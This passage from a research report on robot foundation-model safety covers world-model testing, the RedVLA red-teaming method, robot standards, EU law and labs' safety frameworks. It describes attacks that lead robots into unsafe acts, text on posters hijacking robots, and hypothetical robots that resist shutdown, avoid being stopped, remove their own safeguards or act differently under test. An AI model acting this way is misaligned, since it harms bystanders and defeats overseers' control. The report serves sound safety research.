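Here $R_i$ is the physical success rate of policy $i$, $n$ is the number of policies, and the last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of physical trials, and the world model predicts 50%, 55% and 20%. It swaps the first two, whose physical success rates differ by 0.10, so the score is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. This is a good score, although every prediction is 15 to 30 percentage points too low.

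Choromanski and colleagues also tested unfamiliar scenes by changing the background, adding soft toys or giving the robot a new object to handle. For their best policy, the world model correctly predicted that new objects would reduce performance the most and toys the least. The score was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Comparing different policies on new objects was harder because all of them did badly.

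These results are good evidence that a world model can help developers choose between versions of a policy. Certification requires the actual rate of harm, though, and a world model that underestimates how often a policy succeeds may also underestimate how often it causes harm. For example, if the robot in the predicted video drops a knife that the real robot would have put down beside a toddler, the video makes the robot look both clumsier and safer than it is.

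The physical trials also provide little evidence about rare harm. Even if all 1,600 had been harmless, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about one harmful trial in 530.

The world model may be more useful for discovering dangers. The researchers edited hazards into the starting images and ran their best policy. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it didn't remove a pair of scissors first. Both errors happened again when the researchers recreated the scenes with physical props. They report examples but no detection rate, so it isn't clear how many dangers the world model would miss. It sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and eight seconds is too short to show slow hazards, such as a towel left beside a lit burner.

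### Searching for dangerous scenes with RedVLA

Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for failures in VLA models, using simulation. It keeps the instruction the same and adds one object to a harmless scene, in a place where the robot might hit it or pick it up by mistake.

To choose the place, the software records the gripper's path in the original scene and identifies where it travels, grasps or moves back and forth. It puts the object in one of these regions and runs the policy. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object closer to the gripper's path:

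$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the object's position in round $k$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step, initially 1 centimetre. For collisions, $x^*$ is the point where the gripper came closest to the object. For unwanted grasps, it is the point nearest the object where the gripper closed. If the gripper passed 6 centimetres from a glass, the next round starts with the glass 1 centimetre nearer to that point. The software takes a smaller step if the new position is physically impossible, such as inside another object. The software doesn't need access to the model's weights.

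Zhang and colleagues tested six models, with up to ten rounds of search:

| Model | Unsafe act triggered | Task completed in the altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% |

Acts that are unsafe at a single moment, such as hitting something fragile, were the easiest to trigger, at more than 95% on average. The rate was 88.9% for harm that builds up through repetition and 66.1% for harm that requires two events in a particular order.

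More capable models were easier to lead into unsafe acts. The search succeeded much more often against OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 97.1% of the original tasks, than against OpenVLA, which completed 76.5%. A less capable policy may fail too early in a task to cause harm, as *HazardArena* also suggested.

In a small physical test, Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on robot arms in three pick-and-place tasks. They put a knife on the object the robot had to pick up, or cups in the robot's path. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, so the problem also occurs outside simulation.

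These percentages measure how often the robot hit or grasped hazards that researchers had put where it was likely to do so, so they are not accident rates. Suppose a knife lies on top of the object a robot needs in one household task out of 10,000, and the robot grabs the knife 60% of the time. It would then grab a knife in 6 out of every 100,000 tasks. RedVLA helps to estimate the 60%, but only data from homes could show how often a knife is in the way.

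The 95.5% also seems to reflect repeated attempts. When the researchers reran the final scenes for π0.5 on the same model, a single run triggered the unsafe act 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% before the search had moved anything. A scene that goes wrong in a quarter of runs has a 94% chance of going wrong at least once in ten independent runs. The hazards cover damage to property, the robot and its surroundings, and misuse of dangerous items, but not direct injury to a person.

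The unsafe runs also provided training data for a guard, a small network that monitors π0's internal signals and halts the robot when it estimates that the risk is too high. The guard cut the rate of unsafe acts from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks in its training data, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two unfamiliar tasks. Success at harmless tasks fell by about 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively. This is a large improvement for a modest loss of performance, but a guard that still allows nearly half of the unsafe acts on unfamiliar tasks can't serve as the main protection. RedVLA is better suited to finding hazards that engineers have overlooked, although it can only try the objects and violations that its designers listed.

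### What the robot standards require

Engineers of conventional machines usually rely on analysis and design as well as testing to show that failures are rare, rather than just running the machine and waiting for it to fail. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots and the work cells around them, both take this approach.

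The process starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the robot could hurt someone, then estimate how serious each injury would be, how often people come within reach and whether they could get out of the way. For each significant hazard that they can't design out, they specify a protective measure, often a safety function such as stopping the arm when someone crosses a light curtain.

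The greater the risk, the more reliable the function has to be. Robot engineers usually express this as a performance level, from a companion standard called ISO 13849-1. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which correspond roughly as follows:

| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 in a million |
| d | 2 | 1 to 10 in ten million |
| e | 3 | 1 to 10 in a hundred million |

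Engineers then validate the function by checking the design and testing it, for example by cutting a cable to see whether the robot stops.

Engineers can calculate very low failure rates for systems made of simple parts instead of measuring them. Suppose a stop circuit has two contactors, each of which fails once per million hours, and a test every 1,000 hours reveals any failure. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing between tests, so both fail in the same period about once in a million periods, or once per billion hours. Engineers must also allow for causes that could disable both at once, such as overheating.

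Software doesn't wear out as hardware does, so IEC 61508 sets rules for how engineers develop it. They write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to a part of the design, and test that the program meets it. A VLA policy doesn't fit this process because nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a hand, or trace that requirement to particular weights. A second copy of the network would share its errors, so it is not an independent backup. Hazard analysis also depends on engineers knowing what the machine will do, but an owner can give a VLA-controlled robot a task that nobody analysed.

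Retraining also makes it harder to tell what needs retesting. When engineers change a few lines of conventional code, they can usually work out which functions the change affects and retest those. Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a network, so a robot that has learned to fold towels better may also reach for a knife differently. Freezing the weights ensures that the installed version is the one the engineers tested, but it doesn't solve the other problems. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Li and colleagues still list certified robustness over a robot's whole movement as an open problem.

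### A certified safety function around an uncertified policy

A manufacturer can avoid certifying the policy by certifying a separate safety controller with its own sensors. If the arm's speed, its position or the distance to the nearest person crosses a limit, this controller slows or stops the arm, whatever the policy commands.

This also makes the statistics manageable. Suppose the policy moves dangerously close to someone once per 100 hours, and the safety function misses one such movement in 10,000. If the two kinds of error are independent, the robot causes harm once per million hours:

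$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

By the rule of three, 300 hours without a dangerous approach would support a rate of at most one per 100 hours, and 30,000 stops in front of a mannequin without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. Both results are far easier to obtain than three million hours among people. However, multiplying the two rates assumes that the policy and the safety system fail independently, and dim light could cause the policy and a camera-based safety system to miss the same hand.

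The manufacturer can then retrain the policy without recertifying the safety function, as long as the original assumptions still hold. If the new policy approaches people dangerously once an hour, harm becomes 100 times as frequent, even though the safety function hasn't changed. A new task, such as cutting with a knife, could also make the existing force limit inadequate. The manufacturer therefore has to monitor how often the safety function intervenes and repeat the hazard analysis when the robot's tasks change.

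The certificate would cover only action safety, such as a guarantee that the arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s near a person. It also depends on the robot having a safe way to stop, which humanoids often lack. For decision safety, developers still have to rely on red teaming and tests such as ASIMOV, neither of which gives a failure rate that an engineer could use in the calculation above.

### The law in the European Union

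In late 2026, the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs the safety of robots sold as machinery in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the Machinery Regulation fits together with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the AI Act and Machinery Regulation enter into force |
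| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in certain regulated products, and equivalent rules for machinery are due by this date |

According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an overview by a law firm, the January changeover has no transition period.

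According to *Regulation on machinery products*, a European Parliament summary of the law, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for six categories. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Gowling WLG interprets this as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) considers it unclear whether the wording includes networks that stop learning before sale, as most do. Either way, the category concerns safety functions, so a robot may not need an outside assessment on this ground if its VLA policy only performs tasks and a conventional controller handles the safety functions.

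The 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved machinery out of the part where the high-risk rules apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under both laws.

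Machinery has no equivalent AI-specific rules until the Commission acts, as Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects. But the AI Act's rules for AI in products won't apply until 2 August 2028 either, because the same amendment postponed them. The move therefore creates a gap only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. The general safety requirements for machinery apply in the meantime.

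It is less clear whether the new rules will cover a VLA policy itself. Under the amended AI Act, a safety component can be any component whose failure endangers people, which seems to include a policy that moves a heavy robot arm. However, according to the amendment's preamble, a system intended solely for automation has no safety function.

Under the preamble to the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers should assess the risks of software updates they already foresee and of behaviour that is meant to evolve. A company that plans to retrain a robot's network every month therefore has to assess those updates before it knows what the retrained network will do. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must then have the machine's conformity assessed again.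 This could apply to a restaurant that fine-tunes a serving robot on its own recordings.

Some robots fall partly or wholly outside these rules. The Machinery Regulation lets exhibitors show machines that don't comply at trade fairs and demonstrations if they display a sign and take adequate measures to protect people. It excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, as well as household appliances that come under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. The preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example of such appliances, but it isn't clear whether a home robot that clears tables would count as one too.

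## Alignment research or conventional safety engineering

Building a certified controller that stops a robot arm when it gets near a person is conventional safety engineering, while teaching a policy not to give a knife to a toddler is closer to alignment research. People who work on AI and robots disagree about which discipline should lead, and some think robots need a separate field of research.

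### The case for engineering

For decades, engineers have used the hazard analysis and standards described earlier to make dangerous machines safe enough to work beside. RAND, an American research organisation, expects robots to do more good than harm in most contexts and says that existing best practices could reduce the risks "if properly applied". But it also warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

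One view is that a learned policy makes safety engineering harder but doesn't require a new discipline. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, describes the harms of existing AI systems as "normal engineering risks" that are hard but "not categorically novel". He contrasts them with fears that come from projecting human traits, such as sentience, onto machines.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun has applied similar reasoning to robots that take over the world. In a half-joking post quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he wrote that building them would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like giving a car a huge engine and no brakes. More recently, according to Crest Africa, he proposed hardwiring AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as "don't run people over".

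*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that hardwiring an agent's drives is not enough to make it safe, because someone still has to write drives that produce the right behaviour. In the design it criticises, these drives determine how the agent behaves. One might reward a legged robot for standing up, for example. The Unitree robot that kicked a man after falling may have learned from a similar reward.

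The engineering case also relies on the market, because few people will buy a robot that hurts them. Even *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new nonprofit that promotes separate research, accepts much of this. It notes that robot foundation models typically succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts in controlled tests, and says developers must fix the ordinary failures "or they will not have a product they can sell". It focuses on robots that pass their tests and then cause unexpected harm.

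Alt and colleagues reply with the example of British factories in the 1830s, which caused large numbers of amputations, particularly of hands and fingers, before regulation came. The factory owners who bought the machines were not the ones injured, so they had little market incentive to demand safer machines. The same could happen with robots that endanger restaurant guests or museum visitors.

### The case for starting with language models

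Many alignment researchers have seen robots as a distraction. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an older explainer from a group concerned with extreme risks, says the main worry "isn't with robots but with intelligence itself". A misaligned superhuman AI would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Even if nobody could build a robot, it could make money, manipulate leaders and pay people to do physical work.

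*A rant against robots* adds that robots are a misleading example for thinking about control. A robot is easier to unplug than Bitcoin, which runs on computers all over the world. A person might also have time to notice a robot behaving suspiciously, whereas YouTube's algorithm makes millions of recommendations a minute. The first contrast is useful, but the second is much weaker for VLA models, which send commands faster than a person can review them. The essay's claim that robots "just aren't here" is also outdated. It was true of self-driving cars when the essay appeared, but they now carry paying passengers.

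The remaining step in the argument is that capable AI will solve robotics later. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that once AI systems have automated AI research and become superintelligent, "soon they'd solve robotics". *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will transform the physical economy first by directing human workers, which could raise output tenfold within a few years, and only later through fully autonomous robot factories. If events follow this order, aligning the language models matters most, because they will design the robots and may control them.

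Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that progress in robotics "isn't just an intelligence problem" and that forecasts of AI solving robotics never specify what it would have to solve. Alt and colleagues doubt that robotics is a single problem that can be solved. They expect companies to put AI into more and more physical settings while it is still acquiring the necessary skills. An aligned superintelligence would arrive too late to protect anyone a robot injures in the meantime.

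A robot body could also let an AI cause harm without human help. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck at a storage unit at Miami's airport. The truck never came, and he went home. The institute argues that an AI with a robot body would not have needed him. However, the allegation concerns a long conversation with a chatbot, and the institute knows of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted. The case therefore also supports the view that the danger starts with the model.

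### The case for separate research

The Physical AI Safety Institute and Convergent Robotics, the lab that Alt and colleagues are launching, both argue that neither alignment research nor conventional safety engineering adequately covers robots. George Pappas, senior author of *Beyond alignment*, told Penn Today that alignment research has made substantial progress on chatbots but not on robots.

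Alignment methods mostly deal with language inputs and outputs. A robot also receives images and touch signals, and an attacker can exploit either. Alt and colleagues cite trials in which text on posters and bags hijacked physical robots, even when the lighting and viewing angle changed. A robot's output is also harder to check, because a monitor has to turn the scene into data before it can judge a movement, and the perception model it relies on to do this may be wrong.

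Safety also depends on where the model runs. Chatbot developers keep their best models on their own servers, where they can block misuse. Robot makers have good reason to run the model on the robot itself, since a lost connection could leave the robot without control. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that this makes it easier to hack the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Engineering methods have the opposite weakness. Barez explains that industrial standards assumed engineers could map a robot arm's path and limit the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. Alt and colleagues say that existing standards cover harm on impact but not later harm from the robot's actions.

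Some of the facts that make an act harmful may not be visible. Chest compressions can break a rib while saving someone's life, but the same force on a healthy person would be an assault. A pulse sensor could help a robot tell the two cases apart, but it is harder to build a sensor that detects consent or the purpose behind an instruction.

The claim that neither alignment research nor conventional safety engineering transfers intact to robots is well supported but modest. The Physical AI Safety Institute itself lists methods that have transferred in part. Researchers have extended reachability analysis, a method from control theory for working out which states lead to danger, to learned policies. The institute's founders have used interpretability, the study of a network's internal signals, to steer VLA models. These successes suggest that much of the work will be adapting and combining existing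 methods. Both organisations exist to promote or do this research, so they have an interest in presenting it as a distinct field.

### Three cases

**An arm hits a bystander.** Engineers already have working protections against this, the certified safety controllers and force limits described earlier. Alignment research adds little, because the arm has to stop within a fraction of a second even when the policy is wrong. These protections are less complete for a humanoid that falls when it stops, but fixing that is also an engineering problem.

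Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler. As explained earlier, physical limits don't prevent this. Engineers could remove the hazard by keeping knives out of the robot's reach, but a kitchen also contains medicines, hot pans and plastic bags, and a robot that could touch none of them would be of little use.

Alignment research offers a partial solution in refusal training, which stopped π0 from handing dangerous objects to a mannequin in *HazardArena*, though the tests closely resembled the training. No one in either field can yet say how often a general-purpose home robot would make this mistake. Better language models may not be enough, since more capable planners have not always been safer.

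A robot may pursue its task against its operator's wishes, for example by continuing to clear plates after being told to leave them. Engineers can halt it with a hardware stop, but keeping it from learning to avoid being stopped is a problem for alignment research. Researchers have proofs for simple learning methods and have had some success with clearer instructions. They have no method that guarantees a large trained policy won't resist shutdown.

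This case is also a problem for the way engineers calculate reliability, because a robot that learned to work out of its supervisor's reach could make a stop circuit useless even if every part of it worked. Alt and colleagues suggest that a robot with access to its own hardware might even remove its safeguards. They cite no robot that has done so. The risk is remote for a kitchen arm bolted to a bench, but it would deserve more attention in a factory where robots maintain other robots.

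### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best precedent for the engineering view. They use learned models in public places, and Alt and colleagues acknowledge that the self-driving field has the best-established safety methods in physical AI and has had considerable success on the road. But car safety focuses on avoiding collisions, while most physical work requires contact.

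For a car, the basic rule is to keep the distance to other objects above some minimum. A gripper needs a force that is neither too low nor too high. To lift a cup of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force $F$ such that

$$\frac{mg}{2\mu} \le F \le F_{\max},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\mu$ is the friction between finger and cup, and $F_{\max}$ is the force that crushes the cup. Suppose a thin plastic cup of hot tea weighs 300 grams and collapses at 6 newtons. With $\mu = 0.4$, the robot has to press with at least 3.7 newtons, so any force between 3.7 and 6 will do. If the cup is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2, the minimum rises to 7.4 newtons. No grip of this kind is then safe, because the cup either slips or collapses, and the robot has to support it from below.

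Which contact is allowed also depends on the task. A robot that passes someone in a corridor should not press on their shoulder, but one that helps them out of bed may have to. A filter that only keeps the robot at a distance would prevent the second task.

Safety is also harder to measure statistically for a home robot than for a car. A car does one kind of task, so each mile adds to the evidence about a single measure, such as serious crashes per million miles, while a home robot's experience is spread over many tasks. If three million hours without a serious injury are divided equally among 1,000 tasks, each task has 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, that shows only that the rate for each task is below one serious injury per 1,000 hours.

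Driving also requires understanding context, such as that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road, and a car can't always stop safely on a motorway. A clearer objective hasn't prevented every accident either. The Physical AI Safety Institute points to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and to delivery robots that shattered two bus shelters in Chicago in 2026. Self-driving cars show that companies can deploy a learned controller when its task is narrow and its failures are easy to count, but they are much weaker evidence about a robot that does whatever its owner asks.

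### Whether advanced AI may come from robotics

The Physical AI Safety Institute takes seriously the idea, which it calls speculative, that the most advanced AI could grow out of robotics. If that happened, starting safety research with language models would be a mistake even for people who care only about the largest risks. Robot data is scarce and mistakes are expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to build AI that learns from little experience and keeps learning. If they succeed, the institute says, the field's concentration on language models is a bet it has made without realizing it.

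A deeper argument rests on the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that some cognitive abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, develop more efficiently in a system that can act on the world. Babies, for example, learn by controlling their own bodies. Alt and colleagues suggest that training on physical tasks could therefore produce a sudden improvement on other tasks. Eric Jang (2024), a roboticist then at the humanoid maker 1X, makes the related claim that all AI software converges to robotics software. That could be true even if robots are not the route to general intelligence.

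The evidence so far favours moving from language and perception to action, since VLA models usually start from networks trained on text and images. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model, learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the paper's abstract, which Language Log reproduces in *AMI not AGI?*. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version of the model controlled robot arms without additional training for those arms. Models may therefore be able to learn from video much of the physical knowledge that the embodiment hypothesis attributes to acting in the world.

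Alt and colleagues cite π0.5 as evidence that web training alone is not enough, because 97.6% of its training examples came from a mixture of other robots' data, web images and written subtask labels. The mixture includes web data, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of having a body. The evidence also concerns skill at household tasks, which is narrower than general intelligence.

They say they would no longer believe that advanced robots need their own model-level safety methods if strong physical skills emerged from training on text alone. They would still want fast monitoring of robots and better ways to specify safe behaviour. V-JEPA 2 doesn't meet this condition because it learned from video.

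### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on whether safety training carries over from words to movements. If it carried over reliably, even in unfamiliar scenes and under attack, work on language models would cover most of decision safety. Models refuse less often when they respond by pointing than by writing, which suggests that it doesn't carry over reliably. However, the institute's founders found that concepts from a model's earlier training survive when developers adapt it for robots, so later methods may be able to use them.

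A second dispute is about testing. If simulated tests reliably predicted harm on physical robots, and standards bodies found an accepted way to certify a learned policy, robot safety would become largely an engineering problem. The Veo experiments showed that a world model can rank policies well, but not that it can measure rare harm. Alt and colleagues also expect advanced models to recognise simulations as tests and behave differently in them. Language models sometimes recognise tests, but the claim that robots will do so and change their behaviour is still a prediction.

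It also matters whether robots with dependable hands arrive before AI can automate robotics research. The Physical AI Safety Institute thinks they could. General-purpose models already write robot control code, which is some evidence against this view, but the low success rates of humanlike hands suggest that hard physical problems remain. Nobody has good enough evidence to say which will come first. Vinje accepts that a highly capable AI might soon solve robotics, but still wants more safety researchers to work on physical AI now.

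## How much attention alignment researchers and developers give to robots

Whether more safety researchers should work on robots depends partly on how many already do. Roboticists publish a good deal on the safety of robot foundation models, while alignment researchers seem to do much less, and the companies that build the models differ widely in what they commit to. In a call for workshop papers, Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, a co-founder of the Physical AI Safety Institute, claims that these models are nearing widespread deployment, but exaggerates in saying that almost nobody is working on their safety.

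### Research by roboticists

Alt and colleagues want more work on robot safety, but they also describe a comprehensive body of research on the weaknesses of physical AI systems, including several surveys. Much of the work on VLA models is recent. SafeVLA and AEGIS date from 2025, and KNOWS, ShieldVLA, RedVLA and HazardArena followed in 2026. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also funds research into ways to be confident that robots controlled by foundation models will behave as intended, through a programme called SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments).

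There appears to be no reliable count of this research, and any total would depend heavily on how safety research is defined. *SafeFall* has "safe" in its name but trains humanoids to protect themselves from damage, not to protect people nearby. A search for papers on VLA safety would also miss work on conventional force limits, which probably prevents more injuries today than any filter for VLA models.

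The Physical AI Safety Institute supports its claim that the field is neglected with six example papers rather than a count. These papers apply safety methods to robots run by large models or adapt older methods to broader ideas of safety. Three use interpretability, one uses jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and two extend control theory. The list leaves out SafeVLA and AEGIS, so it understates how much work exists. The institute adds that papers on making robots more capable far outnumber these safety papers, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for either group.

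Some gaps in attention are easier to identify than the total amount. Alt and colleagues say that most current work deals with failed tasks or immediate injuries caused by unreliable models or deliberate misuse. There is much less research on robots that learn to avoid being stopped.

### Alignment researchers and the new organisations

Nobody seems to have counted the alignment researchers who work on robots either. The main organisations trying to recruit them date only from 2026, which suggests that there are few.

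The Physical AI Safety Institute aims to train and connect researchers but doesn't plan to run its own laboratory. Its main programme will be a 12-week fellowship that provides a mentor, a stipend, computing power and access to physical robots. It also plans two workshops a year and, in 2027, a free online course. The institute follows the example of MATS, a fellowship that has helped hundreds of people start research on the safety of language models. According to the institute, robot safety has no equivalent, so researchers with the right skills tend to work on making robots more capable instead.

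Convergent Robotics will do research itself. It plans to attack advanced robot models in realistic scenarios to find their weaknesses, and to use physical robots from the beginning. It is looking for collaborators in biosecurity, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

Both groups have organised workshops at established conferences. Alt and colleagues helped run the first Workshop on Safe Physical AI at IJCAI, a general AI conference, which brought together researchers in machine learning, robotics and AI ethics. The institute scheduled its first Science of Physical AI Safety Workshop for 12 November 2026 at CoRL, a robot-learning conference, in Austin, Texas. It invited four-page papers on topics such as interpretability, jailbreaks, runtime monitoring and safety benchmarks, and welcomed negative results.

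Three of the four speakers Häon announced work mainly on robotics, including Vikas Sindhwani, who leads work on robot safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The fourth, Thomas Fel, works on interpretability. Four speakers are far too few to measure a field, but the list suggests that the workshop draws more on roboticists who became interested in alignment than on alignment researchers who moved to robots.

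Robot research takes more equipment and time, which is one reason for the difference. Someone studying a language model can often begin with online access to the model and a consumer graphics card. The institute says that serious work on a robot model typically needs a robot, a simulator and enough computing power to train policies, and that few academic groups have all three. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot resists shutdown can run 1,000 trials overnight. If each trial on a physical robot took five minutes, including the reset, 1,000 trials would take about 83 hours of uninterrupted robot time.

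### Whether safety funding rounds to zero

The institute says that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build physical AI models, while, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero".

News coverage supports the part of the larger figure that is easy to check. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) confirms Physical Intelligence's most recent round in the institute's table. Adding the earlier rounds of $400 million and $70 million, which The Robot Report also covered, gives the institute's total of $1.07 billion for the company.

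However, the $18.7 billion total is a poor measure of research spending, and could be too high or too low. About $10.8 billion of it went to companies focused on humanoids, which also have to pay for hardware and factories. Another $1.23 billion went to World Labs, for which robotics is only one of several possible uses. The total also leaves out what Google DeepMind and NVIDIA spend on robot models from their own funds.

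The safety figure is above zero because the institute has a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, but any amount below $9.35 million rounds to 0.0% of $18.7 billion. If universities also employed 100 researchers on the safety of robot foundation models, at $150,000 a year each, that would add only $15 million a year, or 0.08% of what the companies have raised.

Counting safety engineers inside the companies could change the figure much more. If 2% of the money the companies raised went to safety, the total would be $374 million. The word "dedicated" seems to exclude this spending, which companies rarely disclose. The institute's claim is therefore credible as a description of grants to independent researchers, but it doesn't show that robot makers spend almost nothing on safety.

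### Robots in the developers' safety frameworks

For the most severe risks from their models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes the dangerous abilities they look for and the precautions those abilities would require. None of the frameworks has a separate risk category for robots.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists five areas for further research:

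- acting for a long time without human direction
- behaving differently in tests than in real use
- surviving and copying itself independently
- undermining safeguards
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a realistic scenario in which the harm is severe. The outcome must also be one that could not have been achieved with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

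Everyday robot accidents fall far below this level. At a rate of one serious injury every ten days, the 50,000 home robots in the earlier example would take more than 50 years to injure 2,000 people.

A sudden fault across the whole fleet comes closer to meeting the conditions. If a bad update gave each robot a 4% chance of gravely injuring someone before the company could stop it, about 2,000 people would be gravely injured within a short time. That could meet the conditions on severity and immediacy, but the condition on measurement would be harder to meet because rare harm is difficult to test for.

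OpenAI's existing categories would still cover some of the worst cases. The highest threshold for biology includes a model that can be "connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat without human help, which could describe a model running an automated laboratory. The cybersecurity category mentions hacking industrial systems, so it could cover an attack on a robot fleet's update server. The research category on self-copying models includes resistance to shutdown, but only as part of activity that causes severe harm. No category would cover a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, though OpenAI says its other safety measures address many harms below the framework's threshold.

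These categories may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The two developments that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites to show that risk is growing are both digital: the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold.

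In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a series of protections, starting with keeping models in sandboxes during research. As explained earlier, a robot's sandbox only approximates the physical world.

Anthropic's categories are similar. Its page on voluntary commitments lists the risks that its Frontier Compliance Framework assesses: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's separate *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and its update notes (Anthropic, 2026) describe capability thresholds for producing novel chemical or biological weapons and for automating AI research.

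Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its analysis of harm from misaligned models used inside the company. The distinction would also be useful for robots, although they work in physical settings such as kitchens, which are very different from a company's internal computer systems.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its description of the framework in April 2026 to add another level of tracked capabilities in some areas.

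| Company | Main risks in its framework | Closest match to a dangerous robot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A model that runs equipment to make a biological weapon |
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | A model that escapes human control |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A model that interferes with its operators' ability to shut it down |

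The lack of a robot category is understandable for companies that mainly sell software, but their general-purpose models can already control robots, as GPT-6 Astra did in the simulated household competition described earlier. OpenAI has also invested in Physical Intelligence.

### Anthropic's rule on physical actions

Anthropic deals with robots more directly in its *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses its models, including through other companies' products built on Claude. According to ConductAtlas's analysis, the version that took effect on 12 November 2026 lists physical action as a high-risk use, alongside areas such as medicine and law. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that when a model acts autonomously through hardware, a qualified person must observe it and stop it if necessary.

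This is a clearer commitment on robots than anything in the three companies' lists of severe risks, and it covers ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. But it relies heavily on the observer, who may react too late to stop a fast movement. The rule suits a language model that plans a job in steps better, since the observer can stop the robot between steps.

ConductAtlas says that high-risk uses also require independent safety controls. If a customer meets this requirement with a separate safety controller, the robot can stop without waiting for a person. Anthropic would struggle to check any of this, because it usually can't tell from a customer's requests whether someone is standing beside the robot. A usage policy also puts the duty on the customer, whereas the severe-risk frameworks commit the developer to testing its models.

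### What robot makers publish

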